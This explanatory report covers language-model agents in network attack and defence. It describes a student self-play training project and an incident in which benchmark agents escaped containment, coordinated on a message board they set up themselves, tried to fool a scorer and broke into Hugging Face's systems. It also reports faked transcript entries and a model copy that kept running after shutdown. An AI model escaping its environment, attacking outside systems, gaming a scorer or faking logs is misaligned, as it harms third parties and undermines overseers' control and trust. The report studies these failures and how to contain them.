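The main appeal of language-model agents is that they give readable reasons for their actions. These reasons mostly described a sensible strategy of deception and analysis, but some were wrong, such as when a model attributed a message to agent 4 that agent 3 had sent. An operator could spot that mistake in a written reason, but not in KEEP's list of probabilities. However, the study did not test whether the reasons determined the actions, and a model can write a plausible explanation for a choice it made on other grounds.

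### Training two language models against each other

None of the language models in that comparison had been trained for the task. Two Stanford students tried such training in a 2026 course project. They set up four machines with real network services inside containers, which are isolated software environments, and used PPO to train an attacker and a defender against each other. Both were based on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. A separate policy chose a machine and a tool, and the language model wrote the command. A filter blocked destructive or out-of-scope commands.

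| Measure | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which the attacker obtained passwords | 5% | 71% |
| Episodes in which it read a protected user file | 2% | 21% |
| Episodes in which it gained full control of a machine | 0% | 3% |
| Defender's commands that ran properly | 51% | 76% |

This is coursework without peer review, and each column comes from a single run. The attacker gained full control only once. The last row shows that the defender learned to write valid commands, but not that it protected the network better. In one episode the students describe, the defender kept deleting vulnerable web pages while the attacker logged in with a stolen password.

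The project also had flawed rewards. A bonus for valid commands led the attacker to repeat harmless scans, so the students reduced the bonus and penalised repetition. The trained attacker got much further into the network than the untrained one but earned a lower average reward, because it attempted harder steps that often failed.

OpenAI has used self-play on a far larger scale. *GPT-Red* reports stable training and more varied attacks when the attacker faced several defenders instead of one, but it studies planted instructions that trick language models, not network defence.

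### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. On July 16, 2026, it disclosed an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent and said it had told law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face did not know who was responsible until OpenAI announced five days later that its own models were.

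The agents had been taking a test called ExploitGym. Each agent gets a piece of software with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI ran the test without its usual safeguards in order to measure the models' full ability, and relied on an isolated environment to keep them away from the internet. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI gives this sequence of events:

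| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May | During training, agents that cannot get files they need start leaving notes for one another in a shared internal service. Some reach the internet |
| June 27 | An alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run. They advise that stopping it is not required |
| July 5–7 | Staff find that agents have taken control of the shared service. They take it offline and close the gaps they know of, and testing resumes |
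| July 8 | Agents create a new message board and reach the internet again |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 19–20 | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads staff to connect their agents with the break-in |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers behind Hugging Face's dataset service and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data, but concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some of the signs and failed to act on others.

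*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 agents found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack. Around 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

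The incident is relevant here because the agents pursued a score in ways that nobody intended, coordinated without anyone planning it, and escaped from their test environment. OpenAI had not trained red and blue agents against each other, and no defender of the kind described in earlier sections was guarding Hugging Face, so the incident doesn't show how KEEP or any similar defender would cope with such an attack.

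### What the agents were after

According to Wijk and colleagues, agents on the message board had worked out within hours how to produce the flag for any task, well before the attack, but they still lacked a way to make a flag look legitimate. This counts against the simplest explanation of the attack, that the agents wanted the answers. OpenAI favours that explanation, describing the agents as looking for solutions online, and Fortune (2026) gave a similar account in July.

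The agents' instructions said that only the intended weakness counted, so they expected a scorer to read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had obtained the flag another way. They spent days looking for a general way to fool this scorer, and they broke into Hugging Face hoping to find records of other ExploitGym runs that would show how the scorer worked. As the investigators understand it, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so an agent could have submitted the flag and passed.

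This explanation fits the attack itself better than OpenAI's does, although some agents had been searching for solutions earlier. It also makes the case a more unusual form of reward misspecification, because the agents responded to their own mistaken idea of how the test would score them, whereas the CAGE Challenge 2 defender leaves a workstation infected because of a flaw in the actual reward.

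Impossible tasks played a large part. No OpenAI model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and some of these may have no solution. OpenAI found that this 22% of the tasks accounted for 93% of those discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47.$$

Agents were also more likely to use the board the longer they worked. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent, which helps with hard tasks but is dangerous when a task is impossible.

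Wijk and colleagues examined the agents' written reasoning and found that agents recognised the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined anyway. Early coverage, a few weeks before, had suggested that the agents did not realise they were hacking. Fortune used that as a heading and quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's own technical report, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The figure of 700 out of 1,200 understates how readily agents joined the attack, because many of the 1,200 were not active at the time. Of the 533 that were active and had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part.

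The investigation had significant limits. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. They had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they left much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. The investigators checked samples by hand but could not rule out that the model had misled them. The main facts are reasonably secure because OpenAI reports much the same events, but claims about motive depend more on which passages the reading agents selected.

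### Coordination that nobody planned

Unlike the DIAL and CommFormer defenders, whose designers gave them communication channels, OpenAI's agents made their own. The first known request, in May, came from an agent that needed a protein database and suspected another agent might have it: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!"

By July, the agents on the message board had something like a division of labour. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of the board's total while it was active, and other agents often passed on parts of their assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with this agent. The agents agreed on signals for pausing or vetoing an action and for claiming ownership of a job, though they still sometimes duplicated work or came into conflict. Many of the messages were in abbreviated English, unlike the one-bit messages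 in DIAL, but Wijk and colleagues still found them hard to interpret without a lot of context.

Some agents ran experiments to get information for the others, even though doing so would probably make them fail their own tasks. ExploitGym assessed each agent separately, so pursuit of an individual score does not easily explain this. They did it partly because many of them had already seen a flag they were not supposed to have, so they expected to fail anyway and thought they had nothing to lose. But the investigators also describe a general inclination to help other agents.

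Training is a likely source of that inclination. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes the habit spread to situations where the tool was unavailable. In one training run behind the internal model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data an agent should not have had, rose sharply.

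The agents had also earned reward for getting around obstacles. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a hidden piece of software by testing how it responded to different inputs. It found a way to read the original, copied it and received the reward. A defender in CybORG can learn to rely on a faulty decoy through the same process, but in this case the fault was in real computer systems and the habit was useful outside the training task.

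### Why the test environment did not hold

The number of agents alone makes containment difficult, and the same arithmetic applies to a team whose members explore at random. If each of 1,200 agents has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%. The true figure could be lower because copies of one model tend to try the same things, so their chances are not independent. But once one agent succeeds and posts its method, the others no longer need to find their own.

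Discoveries also carried over from one run to the next. The internal model had trained while agents were already using the shared service to exchange notes and reach the internet. OpenAI closed the gaps it had found in early July, but agents found new ones within days. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain control of the service. Starting each test with a clean copy of every shared system would have removed those keys and code.

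*Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (Ozer, Erenay and Berber, 2026) uses a simulation to estimate the benefit of several layers of protection. Strong isolation, credentials, monitoring and authorisation together cut simulated incidents by 88% compared with weak controls, while network isolation alone cut them by 25%. The inputs are assumptions, and an incident in the model requires five separate failures, so strengthening several layers was almost certain to work better than strengthening one.

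### What OpenAI changed

On July 20, OpenAI stopped ExploitGym, cut off outbound network access from the research environment and blocked the shared service there, which it later removed. By July 23, it reported that it had shut down all work with the family of internal models involved and restricted access to the weights, the numbers that define a trained model. Six days later, it found another copy still running. On July 25, it also stopped training and using the research model and any models derived from it.

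The August report sets out longer-term work on a more secure research environment, monitoring of the agents' written reasoning, changes to training, and a central process for responding to incidents. Much of this work was still only planned at that point.

Monitoring the agents' written reasoning is promising because they were very open about cheating, but a monitor also needs a trustworthy record of what they did. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they received contained faked entries, in which an agent had run a different command from the one shown. The fakes were small tests and easy to spot. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. Both statements can be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues received.

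OpenAI also argues that its normal safeguards would have detected that the agents' behaviour was unsafe. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software from its public products cut attempts to compromise outside systems to less than 1% of their earlier rate. An automatic reviewer would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it was tested on. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI obtained them after the event, when it knew what to look for. If the same reduction had applied to the 1,200 agents on the message board, up to a dozen might still have tried to compromise outside systems, and it had taken only one agent to start the board.
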